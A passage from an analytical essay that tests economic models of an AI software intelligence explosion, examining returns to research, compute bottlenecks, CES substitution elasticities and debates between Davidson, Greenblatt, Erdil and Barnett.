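With these numbers, one doubling of software doubles the thinking available for research. Research input rises by 41%, which makes progress about 23% faster after the discount for parallel work. But improvements also become about 19% harder to find. The net gain in speed is about 3.5%, so each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before. If the lab's experiment compute doubled too, the net gain in speed would be about 27%.

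An r of 1.2 therefore produces only a mild acceleration, and in the simulation it doesn't last. Davidson and Houlden subtract a constant from r at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limits of software. The median distance to those limits is 11 years of progress, which they convert into about 44 doublings, so r would fall from 1.2 to 1 after about seven doublings. By then progress would be only about 16% faster than when the loop began.

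Whitfill and Wu derive the same condition from a model with different notation. With an elasticity of one, they find that algorithms improve explosively only if the returns to research, weighted by labor's share of the input, outpace the growing difficulty of new ideas, which is equivalent to λα > β. If the elasticity is above one, labor's weight drops out and the older condition, λ/β > 1, applies. The reduction for fixed compute therefore depends on both how well labor can replace compute and how fast compute was growing.

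Other models omit this reduction. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, presented a month after the March report, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) model the whole economy, with labor as the only research input to software. They take r for software directly from Erdil and colleagues, using 0.825 for the chess engine and about 1.3 for other software. Chips can accumulate in their model, but they contribute to software research only by running more AI workers.

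*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the newest estimate in this framework, gives a central value of 1.07 for the returns to efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Its model also leaves out experiment compute. Reducing the central value by 7% to account for scarce experiments would take it below the threshold of 1.

### Testing the reductions against the equations

The August equations, combined with figures on past growth, can also predict how large the correction for compute should be. Davidson and Houlden did not derive their two compute reductions from these equations, and the calculation below is not theirs.

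Suppose software, labor and compute all grew at constant rates for a long time. For software to grow at a constant rate, the contributions of labor and compute must exactly offset the growing difficulty of new ideas:

β × (software growth) = λα × (labor growth) + λ(1−α) × (compute growth)

The measured r is software growth divided by labor growth. Dividing both sides by β and by labor growth gives

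measured r = (λα/β) × [1 + ((1−α)/α) × (compute growth ÷ labor growth)]

The term in square brackets is the factor by which the measured r exceeds the r that applies when compute is frozen. Growth must be measured in logarithms, so a fourfold increase counts as twice as much growth as a twofold one. If compute never grew, the factor is 1 and the measured r is correct. An appendix to the August paper treats r as the ratio of output growth to input growth, which holds in the model only when compute is constant.

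Davidson and Houlden's two compute steps reduce r from 4 to 1.7, a factor of 2.35. At α = 0.5, this factor is one plus the ratio of experiment compute's growth rate to research labor's, so their reductions imply a ratio of about 1.35. If research labor doubled every year, experiment compute would have grown about 2.5-fold annually.

Rough figures for the actual growth rates suggest a higher ratio. Eth and Davidson put the growth in compute for training the most powerful systems at about fourfold a year since 2010. The author counts behind the computer vision estimate imply that research labor grew about 1.9-fold a year. Compute therefore doubled about twice as often as research labor, so the ratio is about 2 and the correction factor is 3. This lowers the estimate of 4 to 1.33 instead of 1.7. The last step in the chain lowers it by another 30%, a tenth for each of three orders of magnitude,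 which leaves a median r of about 0.93.

That is below the threshold, so at the median, software progress would slow down from the start. But with λα still at 0.3, each doubling would take only about 1.6% more time than the last, instead of 3.4% less as it would at 1.2. The two paths would be hard to tell apart for the first several doublings.

The formula gives a similar result for the March estimate. Eth and Davidson halved r at α = 0.5, which implies that compute and labor grew equally fast. If compute had grown twice as fast as labor, they would have had to divide r by three, which would turn their range of 1 to 4 into about 0.3 to 1.3.

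### How far to trust the test

The result depends heavily on α, the weight on cognitive labor, and there is little evidence for its value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests 0.7 because labor accounts for about 70% of US spending on research and development. That figure covers research in general, where experiments may need cheaper equipment than in AI, and the paper cautions that cognitive labor is not the same as human labor. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of two-thirds, which would put α near one-third.

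Their growth rates for OpenAI's compute spending and staff give another growth ratio, about 1.5, which is much closer to the 1.35 implied by the August reductions. But chips also became cheaper per unit of computation, so compute probably grew faster than spending, which would raise the ratio.

The table shows the final median for each combination, starting from 4 before any reduction for compute and taking off 30% at the end.

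| Compute growth relative to labor growth | α = 1/3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 (implied by the August reductions) | 0.76 | 1.19 | 1.77 |
| 1.5 (OpenAI, 2022–2025) | 0.70 | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| 2 (fourfold compute, twofold labor) | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.51 |

With α at 0.5, the median falls below 1 once the growth ratio exceeds about 1.8. With α at 0.7, it stays at or above 1 for all of these ratios, and with α at one-third, it falls below 1 for all of them. The choice of α therefore matters more than the choice of growth ratio, but either choice moves the median by less than the factor of three in each direction that Davidson and Houlden already allow for uncertainty.

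The growth figures may also cover the wrong kind of compute. The fourfold figure is for training the largest models, and nobody has published a comparable series for experiments between 2012 and 2022. Many authors in the computer vision count probably worked at universities, where compute may have grown more slowly than at leading companies. Slower growth would make the correction smaller.

A different way of counting experiments could remove the correction almost entirely. In their alternative model, Whitfill and Wu replace total research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which they calculate by dividing research compute by the compute used to train the lab's leading models. If both grow fourfold a year, the number of such experiments doesn't grow. The growth ratio is then zero, and the measured r needs no correction for experiments. Davidson and Houlden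 use this argument to justify making their first compute reduction small. On its own, that reduction from 4 to 3 implies that the number of useful experiments grew only a third as fast as the number of researchers. That makes sense if most of the value of experiments comes from near-frontier ones, but it is hard to reconcile with the growth in total compute.

The test also combines two effects. The equations describe what happens when compute stops growing as an input to research. They don't include the discoveries that become available at each new hardware scale, and losing these discoveries is the reason for the larger reduction, from 3 to 1.7. Counting both reductions toward the formula therefore favors Davidson and Houlden. If the loss of new scales comes on top of the shortage of experiments, a growth ratio of 2 would give 4 ÷ 3 × 9/16, or 0.75, and about 0.5 after the last step. With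 a ratio of zero, the reduction for new scales alone would leave about 1.6.

Fixed compute may also raise the returns parameter in one way. Whitfill and Wu mention that algorithms probably lose some value as training runs grow, since a method that suited GPT-2 might work poorly for GPT-4. If so, past researchers spent some of their effort replacing methods that larger scale had made obsolete. A lab with fixed chips might avoid part of that work, and its returns would be somewhat higher than the historical record implies. Whitfill and Wu leave this effect out of their model, and its size is unknown.

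The formula also assumes that labor's weight in research stays the same however many AIs a lab adds. The historical data come from a time when compute per researcher was rising. After ASARA, compute per researcher would fall 900-fold at once and keep falling. If labor and compute are complements, labor's weight would shrink as compute became scarcer. A corrected r of 1.2 or 0.93 would then hold only near the start.

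## The speed ceiling when labor cannot fully replace compute

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, a more general formula from economics, lets labor's weight shrink in this way. In Forethought's April note, Davidson uses it to work out how fast software could ever improve on a fixed stock of chips:

Y = [w·C^ρ + (1−w)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, C is experiment compute and L is cognitive labor. Each is a multiple of today's level, so C = 1 and L = 1 give Y = 1. The compute weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor at today's mix. The substitution parameter ρ sets how easily labor replaces compute, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ).

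The exponent 1/ρ is undefined at ρ = 0, but the formula approaches C^w × L^(1−w) as ρ approaches 0. This is the Cobb-Douglas form used in the August paper, with labor's exponent α equal to 1 − w. The March report also assumed ρ = 0, according to Davidson, who thinks this value is probably a bit too high.

### Where the ceiling comes from

The ceiling is easiest to picture when ρ = −1. Suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes instantaneous and the experiments take as long as before, the project takes half as long, so its pace doubles but can't rise further through more thinking. With w = 0.5, the formula gives the same twofold limit.

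For any negative ρ, the ceiling follows in three steps.

1. Compute is fixed, so C = 1 and the bracket becomes w + (1−w)·L^ρ.
2. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as labor grows. At ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labor brings it down from 1 to 0.25.
3. With unlimited labor the second term vanishes. Only w remains in the bracket, and the pace is w^(1/ρ).

Davidson sets w at 0.5. The table adds two other weights.

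| ρ | σ | Ceiling at w = 0.3 | Ceiling at w = 0.5 | Ceiling at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 20 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 410 | 32 | 6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 169,000 | 1,024 | 35 |
| 0 | 1 | none | none | none |

A ceiling of 32 means that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, put to work today, could make software improve at most 32 times as fast as it does now. Some stored copies of the April note are missing their minus signs, so Davidson's ρ = −0.2 may appear as ρ = 0.2. A positive ρ gives no ceiling.

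Researchers disagree about which value of ρ applies to AI research. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other activities run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on whether compute would be a bottleneck mixed. Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution for near-frontier experiments that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it were exactly zero, the ceiling would equal today's pace, so extra labor would add nothing.

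### The weight on compute

The table suggests that w matters at least as much as ρ for the ceiling. At ρ = −0.2, lowering w from 0.7 to 0.3 raises the ceiling about 70-fold, while moving ρ from −0.4 to −0.2 at equal weights raises it less than sixfold. Forethought's April note treats w as the less important parameter, and Davidson keeps w at 0.5 throughout.

The ceiling is sensitive to w when ρ is close to zero, because the exponent 1/ρ is then large in magnitude. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is (1/w)⁵, so a modest disagreement about w becomes a large one about the ceiling. The choice of w therefore matters most in the range of ρ that Davidson considers most likely, −0.2 to 0.

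The available estimates of w come from research budgets. A firm that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to what that input contributes at the current mix, so compute's share of research spending is a reasonable guide to w. At ρ = −0.2, the two-thirds weight on compute in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* gives a ceiling of 7.6, and the 70% labor share of general US research spending gives a ceiling of about 410. The lower ceiling is better supported because it rests on AI industry spending. But spending shares may be a poor guide to w if a lab expects its compute to bring returns later or can't hire the researchers it wants.

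Davidson treats Y as the pace of progress itself. If the August discount for parallel work also applies here, with λ at 0.6, every ceiling would be lower. A ceiling of 32 would become 8, one of 5.7 would become 2.8, and one of 1,024 would become 64.

### A limit on speed, not on level

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes a ceiling on how capable AI can become from a limit on how quickly it can improve, in absolute or percentage terms. The CES ceiling is a limit on speed. A lab that has reached it still improves its software, and under the formula very capable AI could still arrive eventually.

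However, the ceiling on percentage growth falls over time because improvements keep getting harder to find. In the August law, with β at 0.25, each doubling of software lowers the growth rate by 16% when research input can no longer rise. Software then grows roughly as the fourth power of elapsed time. It improves about 16-fold each time the elapsed time doubles, so each 16-fold improvement takes about twice as long as the one before.

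### When a small difference in ρ starts to matter

Davidson's claim that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 differ little until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude rests on a graph. Putting numbers into the formula with w at 0.5 gives a check that is not in the April note:

| Labor, as a multiple of today's | Pace at ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
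| 1,000 | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 66 | 20 | 5.5 |

Davidson's description of the early stages holds at ten times today's labor, where the pace at ρ = 0 is only 14% higher than at ρ = −0.2. At a thousand times, the pace is three times as high, and a lab would get a year of today's progress in about 11 days at ρ = 0 and 35 days at ρ = −0.2. At 100,000 times, the gap is 16-fold. The discount for parallel work narrows the gap at a thousand times to about twofold, so the description is defensible if "early" means up to about a hundredfold, but generous if it means a thousandfold.

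Davidson counts the five orders of magnitude from the human contribution, and the 900-fold rise in labor from deploying ASARA already covers almost three of them. Labor passes 100,000 times the human level after about seven more doublings of software, while the August paper puts the limits of software about 44 doublings away. If ρ is −0.2, the hard bottleneck therefore arrives early in the software explosion.

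### The shrinking share of labor

A negative ρ puts a ceiling on how fast progress can go. It also affects whether progress speeds up or slows down, and does so long before progress reaches the ceiling.

In the CES formula, labor's share of research input is

share = (1−w)·L^ρ ÷ [w·C^ρ + (1−w)·L^ρ]

This share is the percentage by which research input rises when labor rises by 1%. At ρ = 0 it stays at 1 − w however much labor grows, so the August paper can treat α as a constant. At any negative ρ it falls as labor grows, because L^ρ shrinks while the compute term stays the same. A lab with a thousand times today's labor and the same chips would gain far less from doubling its labor than today's lab would.

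The share takes the place of α in the August condition. Each time software doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ × share − β), so progress accelerates only while the share is above β/λ. With Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.6 for λ, and the 0.25 for β that their other medians imply, the threshold is about 0.42. The share starts at 0.5, so a fall of only about 0.08 would end the acceleration.

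With equal weights, the share drops to 0.42 when labor has grown by a factor of 1.4^(−1/ρ). The next table gives that factor and the returns parameter when a lab deploys ASARA. Both columns are new calculations from the August medians and assume the share is 0.5 today.

| ρ | Acceleration ends when labor has grown | r when labor is 900 times today's |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.3-fold | 0.15 |
| −0.2 | 5.4-fold | 0.49 |
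| −0.1 | 29-fold | 0.81 |
| −0.05 | 840-fold | 1.0 |
| 0 | never | 1.2 |

A software explosion that begins with ASARA therefore needs ρ above about −0.05, or an elasticity of at least 0.95, unless the returns to research are better than the August median. That is in the upper quarter of the range Davidson considers most likely and outside every economic estimate the April note cites.

Higher returns make the acceleration last longer, but it still ends. Davidson and Houlden's range for r extends to 3.6, and at that value the threshold for labor's share falls to 0.14. With ρ at −0.2, acceleration would then last until labor had grown about 9,000-fold. Labor would by then be ten times what was available on the day of deployment, which takes a little over three doublings of software.

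The calculations above set labor's share to 0.5 at today's workforce, as Davidson does in April. If it were 0.5 when ASARA arrives, which is closer to how the August paper uses α, progress would accelerate until labor had grown another 5.4-fold, after about two and a half doublings of software. The result also depends on w, the weight on compute. With w at 0.3 and ρ at −0.2, acceleration from today's mix of labor and compute ends at about 370 times today's labor. With w at two-thirds, labor's share starts below the threshold for acceleration.

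Progress can still be fast while it decelerates. With ρ = −0.2, equal weights and the August medians, and counting only the 900-fold rise in labor, software improves at about 4 times its previous rate at deployment, 2.3 times after five doublings and 1.2 times after ten. If software had been doubling every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimated for early 2025, those ten doublings would take a little over two years instead of five. By the definition used here, this thousandfold improvement on the same chips is a fizzle. With ρ = 0 and r constant at 1.2, the ten doublings would take less than seven months.

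The falling labor share may explain Epoch AI's claim that ρ = −0.4, an estimate from US manufacturing, would make a software explosion fizzle after less than one order of magnitude of improvement. Forethought's April note reconstructs the argument from the ceiling of about 6, with Davidson adding that the source of the "less than an order of magnitude" figure is unclear. At ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, the falling share ends acceleration before labor has grown tenfold for any starting r below about 1.8. Epoch AI may have reached its figure another way, but the claim can hold even if progress never reaches the ceiling.

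Whitfill and Wu reach the strictest version of the same conclusion. They show that when the elasticity is below one, research input has an upper bound, so explosive growth requires each improvement in algorithms to make the next proportional improvement easier to find (a negative β in the August notation). They consider this fairly implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, even a fixed number of human researchers without AI would produce an explosion. Their condition applies to the long run and doesn't determine how much software improves before the bound takes hold. For values of ρ very close to zero, that could be most of the improvement that is physically possible.

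*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the effect more generally. The strength of its feedback loop depends on an elasticity that could fall as AI improves for several reasons, including strong complementarity between experiment compute and model capabilities. A model that takes the elasticity from recent data and holds it constant would not capture such a fall.

### A ceiling that rises

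The bound is permanent only if nothing else changes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives the same kind of ceiling for a different scarce input, the research tasks that only humans can do. If h is the share of such tasks, research capacity cannot exceed what the human workforce could produce alone multiplied by h^(−1/(1−σ)), however much automated labor is available. At the paper's baseline of σ = 0.61, this multiple is about 6 when humans must do half of the tasks and about 370 when they must do a tenth.

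This ceiling rises as AI learns to do more tasks. At the paper's central estimates, each doubling of cumulative research input cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold. Research can therefore keep accelerating even with an elasticity well below one, if the automated labor supply also grows fast enough. The condition Whitfill and Wu derived does not apply, because it assumes that the scarce input stays fixed.

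The paper does not extend this result to experiments. The ceiling set by experiment compute would rise only if w fell, as research shifted toward work that needs few experiments, or if experiments needed less compute, so that a fixed stock of chips counted as a growing C. A fall in w is hard to measure in advance. In the April note, Davidson keeps w and ρ constant in the formula but argues that a lab could reorganize its research around abundant labor, perhaps within days or weeks if its AIs think fast enough.

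### Whether today's mix is balanced

Setting C and L to 1 today and giving them equal weights implies that extra compute and extra labor are now about equally useful. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Davidson and Epoch AI had both assumed this without defending it. Since compute has grown much faster than labor, he thought it would be an astonishing coincidence if the two were about equally useful now.

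Greenblatt imagined a world with the same compute as ours in which only one person, Bob, works on AI. Bob is as capable as the median employee of an AI company but thinks at a tenth of the speed. Someone in that world could set Bob's labor to 1, apply the formula and conclude that even billions of superintelligences would speed up progress only about fourfold. Yet the real AI industry, with ordinary human staff, is clearly much more than four times as fast as Bob. Greenblatt also considered a world with today's staff but only a man with an abacus for compute. There, the formula would imply that modern chips could speed up research only about fourfold.

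Davidson replied that neither input is a hard bottleneck today. Labs pay very high salaries for top researchers, and researchers say they want more compute, so both must add a lot at the margin. In Bob's world, a company would pay almost nothing for more compute because Bob could not use what was already there. Davidson called equal weights for the two inputs roughly right for the real world, though they would be unreasonable in Bob's.

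The formula supports Davidson on this narrow point. Suppose today's workforce is 1,000 people, so Bob supplies one ten-thousandth of today's labor, and take ρ = −0.4. The formula puts Bob's pace at about one 1,900th of today's. Compute's share of research input in Bob's world is 2.5%. Using that share as the weight instead of 0.5 gives a ceiling of about 10,600 times Bob's pace, which is the same absolute speed as 5.7 times today's pace. The absurd result comes from applying today's weight of 0.5 to Bob's world, when w has to be measured again for each starting point.

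Greenblatt's historical argument is harder to answer. In the 13 years since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom, Greenblatt estimated that the compute available for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude and the labor at the frontier by three or perhaps four. If labor and compute are in balance today, labor has grown by three orders of magnitude, and ρ is −0.4, then labor's share of research input at the time of AlexNet was about 1%. Doubling the number of researchers then would have sped up progress by less than 1%. At ρ = −0.2, the share is 9% and the gain about 6%. Greenblatt doubted that extra researchers would have helped so little. The formula also implies that companies should spend a shrinking part of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, which Greenblatt thought was clearly false.

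Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor by comparing changes in the ratio of compute to labor with changes in their relative prices. Growth in the ratio alone is not sufficient evidence, since firms buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. Their raw-compute result agrees with Greenblatt, but their result for near-frontier experiments does not, because the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages.

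Davidson found the historical argument against the simple formula "pretty compelling" and moved further toward a ρ above −0.2. But Davidson wrote that the argument is weaker if the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. That number has probably stayed flat or fallen a little, while effective labor has grown perhaps tenfold, adjusting for declining quality and duplicated work. At ρ = −0.4, a tenfold increase in labor makes experiments more of a bottleneck than before, though extra labor still helps somewhat, which Davidson thought was roughly realistic.

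Greenblatt then considered a company with OpenAI's resources that employs only aliens. Their brains work a tenth as fast as ours, and the best of them is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt guessed that this company would be perhaps ten times slower than OpenAI. By symmetry, he argued, a company whose staff were all as good as the best researchers and ten times as fast should be perhaps ten or more times faster than OpenAI. It would be surprising if the gains from better researchers stopped at exactly the level of the people now employed.

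The symmetry is contested because the CES formula doesn't have it. At ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, cutting labor to a tenth slows research about fourfold, while raising it tenfold speeds research up by a factor of 2.4. Someone who thinks scarce experiments limit research can therefore accept that the aliens are slow and still expect little from superhuman researchers. But they must also accept that the aliens would hardly benefit from more compute. Davidson doubted this, since even slow researchers could have computers search automatically through many designs. He called the example probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not a devastating one.

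Greenblatt also sketched a formula without this symmetry between labor and compute. In it, more compute always speeds up research, but labor can multiply the pace only up to a maximum that does not depend on compute. The formula allows a low speed ceiling even if today's mix of inputs is not balanced. It also implies that if a lab kept scaling up both inputs together, further labor would eventually be worthless. Greenblatt found that a bit wild. Davidson did not, because experiments that are tiny compared with the largest training runs may eventually teach researchers nothing. Both thought such a limit was unlikely to hold progress below ten times today's pace.

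## Why Forethought discounts estimates taken from factories

The value of −0.4 for ρ, which puts the ceiling at about six times today's pace, comes from a study of American factories. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett brought it into the debate in early 2025 with Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Much of Davidson's April note responds to them.

### The argument from manufacturing

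Erdil and Barnett accept that the returns to research effort may be high. If effort were the only input, they write, a "software-only singularity" (their name for a software intelligence explosion) would be about as likely as not. But they think research also needs data from experiments, and that effort can replace only some of it. Among the software fields they compare, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but concede that it can't show how far effort could replace them.

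Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so they borrow one from US manufacturing. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) puts the elasticity between labor and capital there at about 0.7. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to the cost of machinery leads factories to use about 7% more machinery per worker. The corresponding ρ is −0.43, usually rounded to −0.4. Erdil and Barnett write that this would make any software-only singularity fizzle out after less than one order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency. After that, AI could speed up its own progress only by helping to produce more chips, which would require deploying it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably well beyond.

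They also point to past automation in research. Software libraries, laboratory equipment and, more recently, AI coding tools have taken over much of researchers' work, but science has not sped up dramatically. They acknowledge that this is evidence about how research tasks depend on one another and doesn't directly bear on whether thinking can substitute for experiments. They consider all of this evidence low-quality and don't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research. Without better data, though, they treat a software explosion as unlikely by default.

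Neither side therefore claimed to have measured ρ for AI research. They disagreed about how much a number from manufacturing should count.

### What economists have measured

The final version of the factory study, which Oberfield and Raval (2021) published under the same title, gives a lower range of 0.5 to 0.7. They used the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants, to compare plants in the same industry in places with different wages. Plants used more capital relative to labor where wages were higher, but not by much, and the elasticity for a single plant was between 0.3 and 0.5.

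A wage rise also moves sales from plants that rely on labor to plants that rely on machines, so a whole industry substitutes more easily than any one plant does. Oberfield and Raval combine the two effects:

industry elasticity = (1 − χ) × plant elasticity + χ × scale elasticity

χ measures how much plants differ in their reliance on capital, from 0 to 1, and the scale elasticity measures how strongly a plant's size responds to its costs. In 1987, χ averaged about 0.1, the plant elasticity about 0.43 and the scale elasticity about 2.9. That gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or 0.68, which matches Oberfield and Raval's average for industries that year. Including shifts between industries brings the figure for all manufacturing to 0.72 in 1987, but it had fallen to 0.54 by 2007. When Oberfield and Raval allow for plants opening and closing, their average ranges from 0.35 to 0.65. Erdil and Barnett's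 0.7 is therefore at the high end of the estimates in the study they cite.

Davidson gives no source for the range of economists' estimates of ρ, −1.2 to −0.15, but it probably comes from *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020). They analyzed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87, which converts to a ρ of −1.22 to −0.15.

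*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021), a larger survey, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and reached lower values. The average was 0.9 when each study had equal weight, close enough to 1 that an economist might see no need for a hard ceiling. It fell to 0.5 after a correction for selective publication. When Gechert and colleagues also gave more weight to the methods they consider best, it fell to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that has an upper bound of 0.6.

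The table converts these elasticities into ρ and into the speed ceiling, using equal weights on compute and labor as Davidson does.

| Estimate | Elasticity | ρ | Ceiling, as a multiple of today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, uncorrected average | 0.9 | −0.11 | 512 |
| Knoblach and colleagues, top of range | 0.87 | −0.15 | about 100 |
| Oberfield and Raval, top of range | 0.7 | −0.43 | 5 |
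| Oberfield and Raval, bottom of range | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected for selective publication | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Knoblach and colleagues, bottom of range | 0.45 | −1.2 | 1.8 |
| Gechert and colleagues, preferred methods | 0.3 | −2.3 | 1.3 |

If the last row applied to AI research, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by about a third. Anyone who finds that absurd has to explain why the factory evidence doesn't apply. Davidson offers several reasons, listed in the April note in roughly reverse order of importance. Some are reasons to trust the estimates less, and others suggest that ρ is higher in AI research.

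### Why the estimates deserve less weight

Davidson's mildest objection, which economists would accept, is that estimates of ρ are messy because it is hard to separate causation from correlation and to measure the inputs. A firm that buys more machines per worker may be responding to higher wages, or to a new technology that favors machines. Oberfield and Raval cite a 1978 proof by Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez that data on output, inputs and their returns over time aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Gechert and colleagues found some published support for any elasticity between 0 and 1.5.

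In June 2026, *The Factor Bias of External Inputs* (Ruzic, 2026) raised another problem. It found that raw materials, imports and offshored services displace labor more than capital. As a result, firms shift their mix of capital and labor 40–80% more when wages change than when the cost of capital does. In a formula with only capital and labor, the two responses would be equal. Ruzic argues that leaving out the other inputs explains the old disagreements over the elasticity.

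These measurement problems don't suggest that the true ρ is higher than the estimates, and the best-documented bias makes the estimates too high. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5 and a noisy method can miss by 0.8 in either direction. A researcher who gets −0.3 knows the result makes no sense and tries another specification, but one who gets 1.3 may well report it. Gechert and colleagues estimate that positive results are six times as likely to be published as negative ones, and correcting for this lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.5. Oberfield and Raval also warn that their estimate is too close to 1 if high-wage areas have more skilled workers than their data show. The measurement problems are a reason to give the estimates less weight, which is all that Davidson concludes.

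Extrapolation is the more serious problem. According to Davidson, economists often estimate ρ in settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Davidson calls extrapolating that far "truly heroic". He also says economists chose the CES form because its mathematics is convenient, not because data have confirmed its shape.

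Within a narrow range of inputs, different values of ρ are hard to tell apart from output alone. With equal weights on labor and compute, doubling labor while compute stays fixed raises the pace of research by 41% if ρ is 0, 40% if ρ is −0.2 and 38% if ρ is −0.4. But with a thousand times as much labor, the pace at ρ = 0 is more than six times the pace at ρ = −0.4. The mix of inputs that firms choose at different prices distinguishes these values better, and many published estimates rely on it, but it still describes behavior only within the narrow range.

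A constant ρ could overstate or understate the bottleneck. It would understate it if substitution became harder at extreme ratios, for example because researchers use up the easy ways to save compute first.

AI research has covered a much wider range of capital-to-labor ratios than factories have. On Greenblatt's rough figures, experiment compute per unit of research labor has grown by four or five orders of magnitude since 2012. Deploying ASARA would cut it 900-fold, or about three orders of magnitude, returning the lab to a ratio the field has already worked with, though on far smaller models. The ratio would leave the historical range only after labor had grown another ten- to hundredfold. Data from AI labs are therefore a better guide than data from factories, even if the AI data are poorer.

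Lower confidence in the estimates helps the case for an explosion even if the best guess stays the same. Someone certain that ρ is −0.4 would expect a ceiling of about 6. If they instead gave even odds to −0.1 and −0.7, the ceiling would be either 1,024 or 2.7. A ceiling of 2.7 barely changes the outlook, since 6 was already low, but a ceiling of 1,024 would not matter until late in the process.

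### Jones and the long run

Davidson also argues that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. If a factory hires more workers but keeps its old machines, the extra workers soon get in each other's way. With time, it can buy different machines or change how it works. Gechert and colleagues find the same pattern, with estimates explicitly meant for the short run about 0.4 lower than long-run ones.

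However, the figures in this debate already include most of this effect. Knoblach and colleagues give a long-run range. Of the estimates that Gechert and colleagues collected, 70% were meant to be long-run, even though the researchers had not adjusted their methods accordingly. Oberfield and Raval used wage gaps between areas that persist for decades, with a correlation of 0.93 between 1990 and 2000, so they measured how plants respond to lasting differences. A further long-run correction would count the same effect twice, unless "long run" means long enough for people to invent new ways of producing things.

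Davidson has this long run in mind and cites the growth economist Charles Jones. Jones's *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (2003) starts from a puzzle. Standard theory allows steady growth alongside a continual fall in the price of computers only if production is Cobb-Douglas, with an elasticity of exactly 1. Capital would then earn a constant share of income, but in many countries and industries that share rises and falls substantially. Jones proposed a production function with an elasticity below 1 in the short run and equal to 1 in the long run, once producers have found methods that suit their new mix of inputs.

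A later paper explains where the long-run value could come from. Jones showed in 2004 that production as a whole is Cobb-Douglas if ideas follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are far better than the rest. Each idea is like a recipe that calls for a certain mix of labor and capital. A single recipe leaves little room for substitution, but a producer with many recipes can switch to one that uses more of whichever is plentiful.

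For AI research, this means that a sudden influx of millions of AI researchers would at first run into the compute bottleneck. Progress would then speed up as the lab found methods that use a lot of thinking and few experiments. Such adjustment takes years or decades in the economy, but Davidson suggests that AIs that think very fast might manage it in days or weeks. In that case, an observer would see a ρ close to 0.

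Growth theory needs an elasticity of 1 for steady growth, but surveys of estimates don't support that value, which weakens the analogy. Knoblach and colleagues reject a Cobb-Douglas function throughout their analysis. Gechert and colleagues find that estimates rise by about 0.004 a year, and at that rate they would match Cobb-Douglas in about 175 years. Oberfield and Raval offer partial support for Jones. In their model, inventors respond to wages, and the elasticity that includes new technology lies between their estimate and 1. Adaptation therefore moves ρ toward 0 but not past it, though Oberfield and Raval don't say how far.

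The other weakness concerns how quickly labs could adjust. Finding new ways to do AI research is itself AI research, so if a lab needs experiments to learn whether a low-compute method works, a shortage of compute also slows the search for such methods. Fast thinking would shorten only the thinking part of that search. A lab might reorganize how it uses existing methods in days or weeks, but inventing a new approach to machine learning could take much longer.

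#### Computing a neural network by thought

Davidson adds a limiting case, which the April note tentatively credits to Greenblatt. Infinitely many AI researchers could do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, so they could carry out any experiment by thinking alone. Labor can therefore in principle replace compute entirely, and a formula with a permanent ceiling must be wrong in the limit.

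This is mathematically correct. But AI researchers also run on chips, and thinking through a calculation uses far more compute than doing it directly. If an AI needed a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word, and each word completed one multiplication, simulating an experiment by thought would take a trillion times as much compute as running it. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would always do better to run the experiment. Davidson says the case is obviously not feasible in practice and uses it only to show that the ceiling isn't a law of nature. The case has no bearing on whether the ceiling holds over the range of labor a lab could actually reach.

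### Smarter researchers and a different kind of capital

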